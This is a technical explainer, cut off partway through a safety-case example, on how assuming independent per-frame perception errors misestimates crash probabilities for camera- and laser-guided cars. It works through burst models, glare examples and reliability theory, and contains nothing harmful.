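# How assuming independent errors at each step distorts estimates of closed-loop failure

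## From an error rate per frame to the probability of an unsafe run

A closed-loop system senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, and its actions change what it will sense next. Self-driving cars, autopilots and some software agents work this way, and the fastest repeat this cycle many times a second. Engineers can usually measure how often the sensing goes wrong in a single cycle, but passengers and regulators want to know how often a whole trip ends badly. The simplest way to estimate this is to assume that errors in different cycles are independent and multiply the per-cycle probabilities. But errors tend to persist. If glare hid a stopped truck from the camera a tenth of a second ago, it probably still does. The estimate can therefore be wrong by many orders of magnitude, too low for some kinds of failure and too high for others.

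### One cycle of a camera-guided car

A car that drives by camera might run ten cycles a second. In each cycle, the camera records an image, and a detector, nowadays a neural network, marks the vehicles and pedestrians in it. A tracker matches these detections with earlier ones, estimates each object's speed, and can keep tracking an object through a short gap in detections. A controller uses the tracked objects to compute braking or steering commands. The car moves, and the camera records the next image from a slightly different place.

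A frame, or step, is one such cycle. A run is one trajectory from its start to a safe end or a failure. The miss rate, p, is the long-run share of frames in which perception fails to report something that is there.

A run is unsafe if it breaks a safety requirement at any point, and these requirements are rarely stated in terms of frames. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) gives the example of a car on a road divided into cells, with a sidewalk beside one of them. If a pedestrian is on the sidewalk, the car must stop one cell short; otherwise it must not stop there. The car could misclassify the pedestrian several times on the way and still stop in the right cell, but a single misclassification when it needs to stop could make the run unsafe.

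Safety often depends on how many errors occur in a row. The loop's tolerance, k, is the number of consecutive errors at which it becomes unsafe. At 72 km/h the car above travels two metres per frame, so ten consecutive missed frames leave it twenty metres less to brake in. Whether it then crashes depends on how much room it had.

### Why engineers multiply

Measuring frame errors takes little time or equipment. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), a study of a camera system that watches for other aircraft, ran 10,000 images through the detector and recorded whether the detector found the intruding aircraft in each.

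Failure rates for whole runs are harder to measure. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock at the research institute RAND, estimated that it would take hundreds of millions of miles of test driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how reliably autonomous vehicles avoid injuries and deaths. Waymo has since reached the lower end of that range, reporting over 270 million miles without a human driver (Waymo, 2026). On its safety data page, the company also reports that its cars are better than human drivers at avoiding crashes that cause injuries, including serious ones. But Waymo describes these data as retrospective validation, and an engineer who wants to know whether last month's software update made the car safer cannot wait for another 270 million miles.

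*The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a car's perception is safe, points out that the perception component handles one frame at a time, while the hazard depends on a sequence of misperceptions. For instance, if the detector repeatedly puts an oncoming car in the wrong place, the automated car may misjudge the oncoming car's speed and turn left in front of it. The paper calls for an explicit "linking expression" between the probabilities of frame errors and the probability of the dangerous sequence, and allows that expression to change with driving conditions.

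Two products are the commonest links. If one error anywhere is enough to spoil a run of n frames, the chance of an unsafe run is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If it takes k errors in a row, the chance that k given frames are all wrong is

pᵏ.

With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of at least one miss in 100 frames comes to 63%, and the chance of ten misses in ten given frames to 10⁻²⁰. (A run of n frames has n − k + 1 places where a series of k errors could start, so its own chance of containing one is at most that many times pᵏ.)

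Both formulas assume a constant miss rate and independent errors. The exact chance of misses in two consecutive frames is the chance of a miss in the first times the chance of a miss in the second *given a miss in the first*. The product pᵏ replaces that conditional chance with p. The formula for "at least one error" likewise assumes that a correct frame doesn't change the chance that the next will be correct.

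### Three assumptions that are easy to confuse

Full independence is the assumption behind both products: an error in one frame carries no information about errors in any other frame.

Conditional independence given the modelled state is a weaker assumption. The miss rate may vary with anything included in that state, such as the distance to the car ahead, and errors are independent only once the state is fixed. The aircraft study made this assumption, using a small neural network fitted to the 10,000 results to set the probability of an error in each state. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) similarly writes the probability of a whole simulated run as a product over time steps of the probability of each perception output given the state just before it.

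In a closed loop, conditionally independent errors are still connected through the car's position. When the detector misses an obstacle, the car does not brake, so it is closer to the obstacle at the next frame than it would have been, and the miss rate is different there. If nearby objects are easier to detect, the next miss becomes less likely. A model of this kind therefore assumes a tendency to recover from misses, which may not happen when the cause is glare or a strangely shaped vehicle.

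The remaining assumption is that the system is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state, and that the state includes whether perception is currently failing. The chance of a miss can then be low after a correct frame and high after a miss. (The smallest version has just two states, failing and working.)

A Markov model can still ignore dependence between successive errors. Badithela and colleagues also build a Markov chain, whose state holds the car's position and speed and the true class of whatever is on the sidewalk. At every step, the model draws a new label for that object from a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class gets each label. The state does not record whether the previous label was wrong. So although the object never changes during a run, a pedestrian whom the detector has just missed ten times is exactly as likely to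 be detected at the next step as one whom it has detected ten times. This is a memoryless perception model, which draws each output from the current modelled state alone. It satisfies the Markov property, as does full independence, so any fault lies in what the state leaves out.

Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that perception performance can vary a great deal between seemingly similar scenes, for example with the angle of the sun. A table averaged over a whole dataset cannot show this variation.

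### Ten seconds of glare

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car follows another vehicle for an hour, or 36,000 frames. For ten seconds, or 100 frames, it drives into a low sun and the detector misses the vehicle ahead 90% of the time. In the rest of the hour it misses 0.1% of the time. Suppose also that, given these conditions, misses are independent from frame to frame. The detector then misses the vehicle in about 126 frames on average, for an overall miss rate of 0.35%, which looks low.

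Let the tolerance be ten frames, and pick ten consecutive frames at random from the hour. The chance that all ten are misses depends enormously on the assumption:

| Assumption used in the calculation | Chance of ten misses in ten frames |
|---|---|
| Full independence | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Conditional independence given distance only | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Markov chain whose state includes "currently failing" | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
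| Conditional independence given distance and glare (the true model) | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |

Assuming full independence makes the estimate wrong by more than twenty-one orders of magnitude. Adding distance to the state does not improve it, because the model still leaves out glare, the one variable that matters. This holds if glare is equally likely at every distance and distance has no other effect on the detector.

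Glare distorts the estimate from the failing-or-working chain much less. In this example, 64% of misses are immediately followed by another miss, and the chain accounts for this. Its estimate is still about thirteen times too low, because a single chance detection during glare returns the chain to its working state, where another miss is unlikely, even though the glare continues. If the state includes glare, conditional independence holds exactly, but only because the example assumes it.

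The chance that the glare produces ten misses in a row at some point in the hour is above 99.9%. The estimate that assumes full independence is optimistic, meaning that it puts the probability of failure below its true value.

Assuming independence also produces an error in the other direction for the same hour. If the hour is divided into ten-second stretches, the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ predicts that 30% of them contain at least one miss. The true figure is about 10%, because most of the misses fall in a single stretch and the others are nearly clean. The difference matters only if one miss is enough to cause a failure, in which case persistence makes failure less likely than the independence assumption predicts.

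The invented hour has real counterparts. In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, upgraded its investigation of Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that the regulator reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A follow-up letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026), describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common in ordinary driving. Nine crashes in a fleet of roughly 2.4 million cars cannot give a rate, and the regulator suspects under-reporting, but the crashes show that perception can stay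 degraded right up to impact. The investigation is about whether the software's degradation detector works. That detector is in effect an attempt to supply the missing "currently failing" variable while the car is moving.

Errors can persist across frames for reasons other than glare. *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) also lists shadows, distance, sensor interference, and the material of the object. A dark surface, for example, reflects little laser light in frame after frame. Fog or a van parked in front of a pedestrian also blocks the view for many frames. The system's own past actions contribute too, because a car that has not braked or turned keeps nearly the same view of the scene, with the sun in the same corner of the image. Piazzoni and colleagues therefore argue that errors should be modelled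 as time series. The usual accuracy scores average over frames, so they cannot distinguish one long gap in detection from many short ones.

### An estimate for a whole vehicle

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, offer a clear example of multiplication in practice. MTBF stands for mean time between failures, and a failure here is a collision. A collision requires a perception error and a traffic situation in which that error would be dangerous. The model treats the two as independent, so the collision rate λ is

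λ = λₚ × p_S,

where λₚ is the rate of perception errors and p_S is the share of driving time spent in dangerous situations. The mean time between failures is 1/λ.

The estimate of p_S comes from 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. A car was counted as being in a dangerous situation if the car ahead of it was braking or the car behind was on course to hit it within five seconds. Such situations made up 30.8% of driving time at 80–100 km/h, 17.6% at 100–130 km/h and 11.5% at higher speeds. The weighted average across the speed ranges was 19.9%.

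To estimate λₚ, they ran PointPillars, a laser-scan detector, on 1.4 hours of recorded driving at five frames a second. They found three misses serious enough to cause severe injury, lasting 17 frames in total. That is 17 frames in 5,040 seconds, or 12.1 an hour (the paper prints "errors/second", evidently a slip). Multiplying by the share of dangerous situations gives a severe collision about every 1,523 seconds (25 minutes), compared with about every 130,000 hours for human drivers on German motorways.

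The 25-minute figure is based on an academic detector that finds about 90% of objects and on the worst-case assumption that every missed vehicle was standing still, so it is not a forecast for a real car. The model's treatment of time matters here because it counts those 17 frames, which came from three events, as 17 separate chances of a collision.

Part of this calculation still holds when misses persist across frames. If misses and dangerous situations are unrelated, the product gives the correct average number of frames per hour in which the two coincide, however the misses cluster, because averages add whether or not the things averaged are independent. Several of those frames can belong to one collision, and a brief miss may cause none, so the product is an upper bound on the collision rate and the estimate is pessimistic in this respect. Counting three events instead of 17 frames would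 raise the estimate from 25 minutes to about 2.3 hours. That figure is too long if even a short miss can cause a crash, because a long miss has more time to overlap with a dangerous situation.

The other assumption, that errors are independent of the situation, can instead make the estimate too low. If low sun blinds the camera and also makes the driver ahead brake, misses and danger coincide more often than the product of their probabilities implies, and the ceiling no longer holds.

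Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that they treat every frame as an entirely new situation, and they give an example. In 1,000 frames, either one miss lasting 500 frames or a hundred misses lasting five frames each gives an error rate of 0.5. For a car that can tolerate ten frames, none of the short misses is long enough to be dangerous, provided they are spread out, while the long one lasts a hundred seconds at their frame rate. They planned to add error duration to the model in later work.

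## A braking loop small enough to compute by hand

Suppose a car travelling at 72 km/h comes up behind a stopped truck, and its detector must keep the truck in view for n = 50 frames, or five seconds, with a miss rate of p = 0.05. The car comes in two versions. In the first, the controller releases the brakes as soon as the detector misses the truck in a single frame, and that lapse is enough to cause a crash. In the second, a tracker retains the truck through nine missed frames and drops it at the tenth, so the tolerance is k = 10.

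The example is much simpler than a real car. The miss rate does not change with distance. The tracker's estimate of the truck's position is good until the tenth miss and useless afterwards, whereas a real estimate gets worse throughout a burst. The car's own motion matters only because it sets the tolerance. Only the spread of misses over the frames is left to vary.

### A detector with two states

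In each frame the detector is either working or failing. If it is failing, it recovers in the next frame with probability r and fails again with probability 1 − r. A burst of misses therefore lasts exactly j frames with probability (1 − r)^(j−1)·r, and its mean length L is 1/r. With r = 0.1, the average burst lasts ten frames, or one second.

A working detector starts to fail in the next frame with some probability a. In the long run, bursts begin as often as they end, so

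(1 − p)·a = p·r, which gives a = p·r/(1 − p).

For p = 0.05 and r = 0.1, a is 0.0053. The detector misses the truck about one time in 190 if it detected it in the previous frame, and nine times in ten if it missed it. Misses are independent when r = 1 − p = 0.95. In that case a equals p, so the previous frame doesn't affect the chance of a miss. The mean burst length is then 1.05, slightly above 1 because some misses are adjacent by chance.

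Telecommunications engineers use the same chain for lost data packets and call it the Gilbert or Gilbert–Elliott model. The parameters a and p are easy to confuse. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) describes a network emulator that used the user's loss-rate setting as a, the probability that a loss follows a success. With a recovery probability of 35%, a setting of 1% produced an expected loss rate of 2.78%.

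The same distinction can change the conclusion about assuming independence. Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, applied the chain to successive runs of a program. They point out that physical constraints make the inputs to control software change slowly, so a program that has failed on one input is likely to fail on the next. They conclude that when failures cluster, assuming independence overestimates the mean time between failures. But they keep the value of a fixed while the failures become more persistent, so the overall share of failures rises too. With a = 0.05 and r = 0.1, a third of all frames would be misses. If p is fixed instead, as it is here, the mean gap from one miss to the next is 1/p, or 20 frames, however the misses cluster.

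### When one miss is fatal

The car without a tracker survives only if all 50 frames are correct. Under independence the probability of that is

0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077,

so the probability of a crash is 0.92.

With bursts, the first frame is correct with probability 0.95, and the detector must then go on working through 49 more frames, each time with probability 1 − a = 0.9947:

0.95 × 0.9947⁴⁹ = 0.95 × 0.772 = 0.73.

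The probability of a crash is about 0.27, so the independent estimate is three and a half times too high.

The detector misses 2.5 frames per run on average in both cases. Under independence, nearly every run contains a miss, and those runs average 2.7 misses. With bursts, three runs in four contain no misses, and the rest average 9.4. One miss is enough to make a run fail, so the other eight cause no additional failures. With bursts, the 50 frames therefore carry about as much risk as six independent frames.

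### When ten misses in a row are fatal

For the car with a tracker, the quickest method is to count the bursts that reach ten frames. A burst that is under way in frame 1 reaches ten if the detector misses the truck in that frame and the next nine:

p·(1 − r)⁹ = 0.05 × 0.387 = 0.0194.

For a burst to start in a later frame and reach ten, the frame before it must be correct, the detector must then fail, and it must fail to recover nine times:

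(1 − p)·a·(1 − r)⁹ = p·r·(1 − r)⁹ = 0.00194.

Such a burst can start in any of the 40 frames from 2 to 41. The expected number of fatal bursts in a run is therefore 0.0194 + 40 × 0.00194 = 0.097.

The expected number of such bursts is slightly higher than the probability of at least one, because a few runs contain two. In *Survival-Time Risk Beyond Low-Order Channel Models*, a study of wireless links used for control, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove that the expected number is always an upper bound on the risk, and a close one when failures are rare.

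The exact probability takes a little more bookkeeping. Let s₀ be the probability that the run is still safe and the last frame was correct, and let sⱼ be the probability that it is still safe and has just had j misses in a row, for j from 1 to 9. After the first frame, s₀ = 0.95 and s₁ = 0.05. Each further frame changes these numbers as follows:

- new s₀ = (1 − a)·s₀ + r·(s₁ + … + s₉)
- new s₁ = a·s₀
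- new sⱼ = (1 − r)·sⱼ₋₁ for j from 2 to 9

The remaining amount, (1 − r)·s₉, is the probability that the run fails in this frame. After 49 updates the ten numbers add up to 0.905, so the probability of a crash is 0.095.

Under independence, r = 0.95, so the same count gives p¹⁰ × (1 + 40 × 0.95) = 39 × 0.05¹⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹². The independent estimate is too low by a factor of 25 billion, although it was too high for the other car, which has the same detector and miss rate.

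Other burst lengths give these probabilities of a crash in 50 frames, all with p = 0.05:

| Mean burst length in frames | One miss is fatal | Ten misses in a row are fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 (independent) | 0.92 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.095 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.093 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Never recovers | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the detector stays in whichever state it started in. It misses the truck in all 50 frames with probability p and otherwise detects it in every frame, so both cars crash with probability p regardless of their tolerance.

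### Why the worst bursts are about as long as the tolerance

The right-hand column of the table rises and then falls. The reason is clearest in the rate at which fatal bursts begin, per frame of driving:

p·r·(1 − r)^(k−1), compared with (1 − p)·p^k under independence.

The factor p·r is the rate at which bursts begin, and (1 − r)^(k−1) is the share of them that reach length k. Because p is fixed, bursts begin less often as their mean length grows. With a mean length of two frames, a burst begins every 40 frames but only one in 512 reaches ten frames, so a fatal burst begins every 20,480 frames. With a mean of ten, a burst begins every 200 frames and 39% reach ten frames, so a fatal burst begins every 516 frames. With a mean of 100, 91% of bursts are fatal, but a burst begins only every 2,000 frames, so the gap between fatal bursts rises again to about 2,190 frames.

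To find the peak, differentiate r·(1 − r)^(k−1) with respect to r and set the result to zero:

(1 − r)^(k−1) − (k − 1)·r·(1 − r)^(k−2) = 0.

Dividing by (1 − r)^(k−2) leaves 1 − r = (k − 1)·r, so r = 1/k, which means the worst mean burst length equals the tolerance.

In a short run the peak shifts towards longer bursts, because the run may begin in the middle of one. The expected number of fatal bursts in n frames is

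p·(1 − r)^(k−1)·[1 + (n − k)·r],

and for n = 50 and k = 10 it is highest at a mean length of about 13 frames. Zheng and colleagues derive the corresponding peak for channels with a longer memory and describe it as a trade-off between persistence and frequency.

As recovery becomes slower, the number of failures rises and then falls, but the share of time that a system spends in failure keeps growing. *Translating Cyber-Physical Control Application Requirements to Network level Parameters* (Ganjalizadeh, Alabbasi and colleagues, 2020) calculates this share for factory robots that receive commands by radio and can tolerate a few lost packets in a row. In the notation used here, the share is p·(1 − r)^(k−1). It is the better measure if a long outage does more harm than a short one. If a car crashes at the tenth miss, the length of the outage after that doesn't matter, so the number of failures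 is the better measure.

Ganjalizadeh and colleagues also checked the independence assumption against a detailed simulation of a factory hall, with a packet every two milliseconds. With 80 robots and a tolerance of one lost packet, assuming independence gave an availability of 99.9% for the link, but the simulated availability was below 99%. Tolerating three lost packets raised the simulated availability to 99.4%, so the link was unavailable 0.6% of the time. About 3% of packets were lost, so if losses were independent, the unavailable share would be 0.03⁴, or less than one in a million.

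Measurements of two radio links show both effects. In *Reliability and Error Burst Length Analysis of Wireless Multi-Connectivity*, Nielsen, Leyva-Mayorga and Popovski (2019) sent a small packet every tenth of a second over a mobile-phone (LTE) link and over Wi-Fi on a university campus. They counted a packet as lost if it took more than 38.25 milliseconds, and each link delivered about 95% of its packets within that deadline. They fitted a two-state chain to each link. The recovery probability was 0.95 for Wi-Fi, which makes its losses practically independent, and 0.26 for LTE, whose loss bursts lasted almost four packets on average.

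With these fitted values, the probability of at least one loss in 50 packets is 93% on Wi-Fi and 61% on LTE. But five losses in a row occur about every 20 seconds on LTE and every 71 hours on Wi-Fi. The 71 hours is an extrapolation, since the measurements covered only a few working days. Nielsen and colleagues therefore recommend LTE for services that a single loss would interrupt and Wi-Fi for those that can tolerate a few.

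### Where the rule of thumb breaks down

When a single error is fatal, assuming independence overestimates the probability of a crash in every two-state chain where a miss makes another miss more likely, that is, whenever r is below 1 − p. The braking loop alone does not establish that independence always underestimates it when a crash takes several errors. Even with a single fatal error, the difference becomes negligible in long runs, because in an hour of driving a miss is almost certain whether errors are independent or come in ten-frame bursts. If r is above 1 − p, a miss makes the next one less likely, and assuming independence underestimates the single-error crash probability. Without a tracker, a car whose detector always recovers after one frame would crash with probability 0.93, slightly above the 0.92 for independent errors.

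For repeated errors there is an exact condition. Independence underestimates the rate of fatal bursts if and only if

r·(1 − r)^(k−1) > (1 − p)·p^(k−1).

Both sides are the same function, evaluated at r on the left and at 1 − p on the right. The function rises until 1/k, then falls. At a low miss rate, 1 − p is far to the right of the peak, where the function is tiny, so almost any persistence raises the failure rate. For p = 0.05 and k = 10, the condition holds until the mean burst length reaches about 5 × 10¹¹ frames, which is 1,700 years at ten frames a second.

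At a high miss rate the condition fails. If p is at least 1 − 1/k, then 1 − p is already at or to the left of the peak, and any added persistence lowers the rate of fatal bursts. For a detector that misses 60% of frames and a tolerance of two, independent misses produce 0.144 fatal bursts per frame, while bursts with a mean length of five produce 0.096. Independent misses already run together so often that lengthening the bursts mainly reduces their number.

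A long run can also reverse the direction of the error, so that assuming independence overestimates the probability of a crash even at a low miss rate. With p still at 0.05, a tolerance of two and an hour of driving, the expected number of fatal bursts under independence is 85, so a crash is practically certain. Because this estimate is so close to 1, any large error in it must be an overestimate. If the misses actually come from a fault that lasts an hour on average, the true probability of a crash is about 10%, because most hours contain no fault.

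### A condition that lasts for the whole run

Persistence can come from a condition that lasts a whole run, such as fog, instead of from a chain. Suppose each run has its own miss rate q, which varies from run to run with mean p, and misses are independent once q is fixed. An engineer who measures only the overall miss rate sees p.

The probability of no miss in n frames is (1 − q)ⁿ for a given run, and E[(1 − q)ⁿ] over all runs, where E denotes the average. The probability that k given frames are all misses is E[q^k]. In both cases independence replaces the average of a power with the power of an average, and the two inequalities

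E[(1 − q)ⁿ] ≥ (1 − p)ⁿ and E[q^k] ≥ p^k

show the direction of the error. They hold because both functions of q are convex, meaning that their graphs curve upwards. A convex function f lies on or above its tangent at p, so for every q

f(q) ≥ f(p) + f′(p)·(q − p).

Because the mean of q is p, the last term averages to zero over runs, which leaves Jensen's inequality, E[f(q)] ≥ f(p). A lasting condition therefore makes a run with no misses more likely than independence predicts, and it does the same for a miss in every one of k given frames.

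For example, suppose one run in ten takes place in fog, where the detector misses half of all frames, and it misses none in the other nine. The overall miss rate is again 5%, but the probability of at least one miss in 50 frames is 0.1, compared with 0.92 if errors were independent. The probability of missing all of ten given frames is 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰, exactly a billion times the 0.05¹⁰ calculated by assuming independence.

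The argument covers k given frames, but the car crashes if ten misses in a row occur anywhere in the run. As q increases, the probability of a crash first curves upwards, then flattens as it nears 1. Over 50 frames, a miss rate of 5% is well within the upward-curving part, and the fog raises the crash probability from 4 × 10⁻¹² to about 0.002. Over an hour with a tolerance of two, the curve is already flat at 5%. Assuming independence would therefore make a crash look near-certain, although only the one run in ten with fog can crash.

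### The general inequality

Both kinds of persistence have the same effect because both make the frames positively correlated, which two frames are enough to show. For the chain with r = 0.1, two consecutive frames are both misses with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, compared with 0.0025 under independence. They are both correct with probability 0.945, compared with 0.9025. Each probability is higher by 0.0425, the covariance of the two frames. This makes a double miss 18 times as likely but lowers the probability of at least one miss from 0.0975 to 0.055. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses the same identity to study the reliability of systems built from several AI agents. It finds that, under positive dependence, multiplying the components' reliabilities underestimates the reliability of a system that needs every component and overestimates that of a system with redundant ones.

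For more than two frames, pairwise covariances are not enough. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, a report from Boeing's research laboratories, proposed a stronger condition, and they published the general theory a year later as *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967). Let Xᵢ be 1 if frame i is correct and 0 if it is a miss. The variables X₁, …, Xₙ are associated if

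Cov[f(X₁, …, Xₙ), g(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≥ 0

for every pair of functions f and g that never decrease when one of the Xᵢ increases. Loosely speaking, any two ways of scoring how well the detector did in a run must tend to be high together.

The product inequalities follow in one step, repeated. X₁ is a non-decreasing function of the variables, and so is the product X₂X₃⋯Xₙ. Their covariance is therefore not negative, which means that E[X₁X₂⋯Xₙ] ≥ E[X₁]·E[X₂⋯Xₙ]. Splitting off X₂ in the same way, then X₃ and so on, gives

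P(all n frames correct) ≥ (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the Xᵢ are associated, so are the variables 1 − Xᵢ, which mark the misses. Hence, for any k frames,

P(all k frames missed) ≥ p^k.

Reliability engineers call these two cases series and parallel systems. A series system, like a chain, fails if any part fails, and assuming independence underestimates its reliability. Assuming independence overestimates the reliability of a parallel system, such as a set of backup generators, which fails only if every part fails.

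We can apply the inequalities only if we know the errors are associated. Esary and colleagues show that independent variables are associated, and that non-decreasing functions of associated variables are too. This covers the fog example, where each frame's outcome depends on the visibility, which all frames share, and on an independent random factor. They also show that a two-state chain is associated if the probability of staying in the working state and the probability of staying in the failing state add up to at least 1. In the example, the sum is 0.995 + 0.9 = 1.895. The condition is equivalent to r ≤ 1 − p, so it holds for independent errors and for any chain in which failure is more likely after a failure than after a working step.

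Many requirements lie between series and parallel. For example, at least 45 of the 50 frames may have to be correct. *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark* (2026) expresses the reliability of such a system as its value under independence plus a sum of corrections, each a measure of dependence multiplied by a weight set by the system's structure. The sum of corrections can be positive or negative, and even strong dependence has little effect where its weight is small.

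### Systems that fail when k neighbours fail

The car with a tracker corresponds to what the reliability literature calls a consecutive-k-out-of-n:F system, a line of n parts that fails if and only if k parts in a row fail. A common example is an oil pipeline whose pumps can make up for one broken neighbour but not two.

*Exact Failure Frequency Calculations for Extended Systems* gives the reliability of such a line as a product of k × k matrices, one for each part, when the parts fail independently. The ten numbers s₀ to s₉ above serve the same purpose for a chain. Papastavridis and Lambiris (1987), in *Reliability of a Consecutive-k-out-of-n:F System for Markov-Dependent Components*, had already found a recurrence for parts whose failure depends on the state of the previous part.

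Persistence can raise or lower the risk because it has two opposing effects. The 50 frames contain 41 overlapping windows of ten, and the run is safe only if every window contains at least one correct frame. Each window is a parallel system, which persistence makes less reliable. The 41 windows together form a series system, which positive dependence between the windows makes more reliable. At low miss rates and in short runs, the effect within windows is much larger.

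In short enough runs, stronger dependence between errors always makes failure more likely. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1990), in *Linear Dependence in Consecutive k-out-of-n*, proved that the reliability of a line with positive dependence between adjacent parts falls steadily as the dependence grows, provided that k ≥ (n + 1)/2. The two-state chain has the same threshold. A run of at most 2k − 1 frames cannot contain two separate fatal bursts, so the formula for their expected number gives the exact probability of failure, which keeps rising as r falls to zero. If the car had only 19 frames instead of 50, the detector most likely to cause a failure would be one that never recovers.

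Association also gives a bound for the whole run. Esary and colleagues prove that the reliability of a system with associated parts is at least the product of the reliabilities of its minimal cuts, the smallest groups of parts whose joint failure makes the system fail. Here the minimal cuts are the 41 windows. The probability that a given window contains only misses is 0.0194, so the run is safe with probability at least (1 − 0.0194)⁴¹ = 0.45. The probability of a crash is therefore at most 0.55. This bound is valid but almost six times the true value of 0.095, because the product is calculated as if the overlapping windows were independent.

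### What the miss rate and mean burst length leave open

All the tracker figures so far are based on a recovery probability that stays the same however long a burst has lasted. Real bursts may not behave this way, and the miss rate and mean burst length are not enough to tell whether they do.

To measure how much this can matter, Zheng and colleagues took a link with a loss rate of 0.2 and a mean burst length of 2.5. They considered every chain that matches these two numbers but in which each step depends on the previous two instead of one, excluding chains with nearly deterministic steps. In a run of 60 packets with a tolerance of 12, the ordinary two-state chain gives a failure probability of 0.015, while the worst matching chain gives 0.24. With a tolerance of 20, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.14, a ratio of about 680. The gap widens with the tolerance because each further step of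 the burst multiplies the error.

They then analyzed recordings from 171 links between small radio sensors. For each link, they chose the shortest tolerance at which the risk estimated from a fitted two-state chain was 1% or less. The measured risk was above 1% on 55% of the links. It exceeded the chain's estimate on 64%, by a factor of up to twelve, although some of the difference may come from conditions that changed between tests. The measured risk was clearly lower than the estimate on a fifth of the links, all of which had short bursts.

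Their simulations of radio channels suggest why the two-state chain can err in either direction. When large obstacles block the signal, recovery becomes less likely the longer a burst has lasted. In one such channel, the probability of another loss rose from 0.76 to 0.92, and the chain was too optimistic. When the signal fades because of reflections, the probability of another loss at first falls as the burst goes on, and the chain is too pessimistic. Glare acts like a large obstacle, so for a tolerance of ten frames, measuring how often bursts reach that length is better than inferring it from their average length.

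### Bounds that need no assumption about dependence

The probability of at least one miss cannot exceed np, the sum of the probabilities for the separate frames, however the errors depend on each other. Here np is 2.5, so the bound is uninformative, since no probability exceeds 1. The bound is informative when p is small enough that np is below 1, and it is exact if two misses never occur in the same run.

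For k misses in a row, the bound is k times smaller. Runs average np misses, and every run with k misses in a row contains at least k misses, so the share of runs with k misses in a row is at most np/k. For the car with a tracker, this bound is 0.25.

No smaller bound can hold in general for this example. The 50 frames can be divided into five blocks of ten. If the detector misses exactly the first block in 5% of runs, exactly the second in another 5%, and so on, then every frame has a miss rate of 5% and a quarter of all runs end in a crash. At the worst burst length, two-state chains produce fatal bursts at 39% of the maximum possible rate, p/k. For other tolerances, this share never drops below 1/e, about 37%.

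The bound is uninformative for long runs. Over an hour at p = 0.05 it comes to 180, and a probability cannot exceed 1. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* dismisses assumption-free bounds for its own systems as too weak to be useful, but they are more useful for the short run considered here. Suppose that the probability of a crash in 50 frames must be at most one in a million. If misses were independent, the car with a tracker would meet this target with a detector that misses 18% of frames. The bound np/k requires a miss rate of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. This is only slightly stricter than necessary if misses come in bursts with a mean length of ten frames, because the miss rate must then be below about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

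## A laser-based car detector and the stopped car ahead

The braking loop used invented numbers, but *The missing link*, by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, makes a similar safety argument for a real detector. It estimates how often a car with a laser scanner would hit a stopped car because its detector failed to find it. The detector is PointPillars, which Oboril and colleagues also used. If misses are independent, at most about one approach in 10,000 is dangerous. But if there is one stopped car in a thousand that the detector always misses, the true rate is about eleven times that bound, and the measured miss rate would hardly change.

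### From a crash down to a single frame

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Salay and colleagues build theirs as a tree of probability bounds. At the top is the probability that a randomly chosen frame of driving is one in which the car crashes because of a perception error. For each type of hazard, they split this into three factors:

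P(crash) = P(situation) × P(pattern, given the situation) × P(crash, given both).

The situation is a stretch of driving in which a wrong action would cause a crash, such as the approach to a stopped car. The pattern is a set of error sequences broad enough to include every sequence that could cause the wrong action. Some sequences in the set may be harmless, and the last factor allows for this. The split follows from the chain rule of probability, so it does not assume independence.

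It also separates driving from perception. How often a car approaches a stopped one depends on roads and traffic, and hardly at all on the detector, so engineers who retrain the detector have to re-estimate only the middle factor. They can't easily measure that factor directly, because a reasonable detector rarely produces a whole dangerous sequence. Salay and colleagues therefore divide the approaches by perception conditions, such as rain or crowding, which affect what the detector finds but not how the car drives, and calculate the middle factor as a weighted average over these conditions.

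At the bottom of the tree, the linking expression converts the detector's error rate per frame into the probability of the dangerous sequence. This expression can differ between conditions even when the frame error and the sequence are the same. In the paper's left-turn example, Salay and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat errors in the oncoming car's position as independent if rain causes them. If the cause is the way the car's surface reflects light, the error will recur in every frame. The probability of the sequence is therefore a product of many small numbers in the rain, but roughly the probability of the first error when the car's surface is the cause.

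### Why fourteen missed frames

The car in the case study drives at up to 40 km/h, or 11.11 m/s, and its detector runs at ten frames a second. At a comfortable braking rate of 2.01 m/s², the car needs 30.7 metres to stop from full speed, and it aims to stop four metres short of the obstacle. So it starts to brake 34.7 metres from the obstacle and stops 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames, later.

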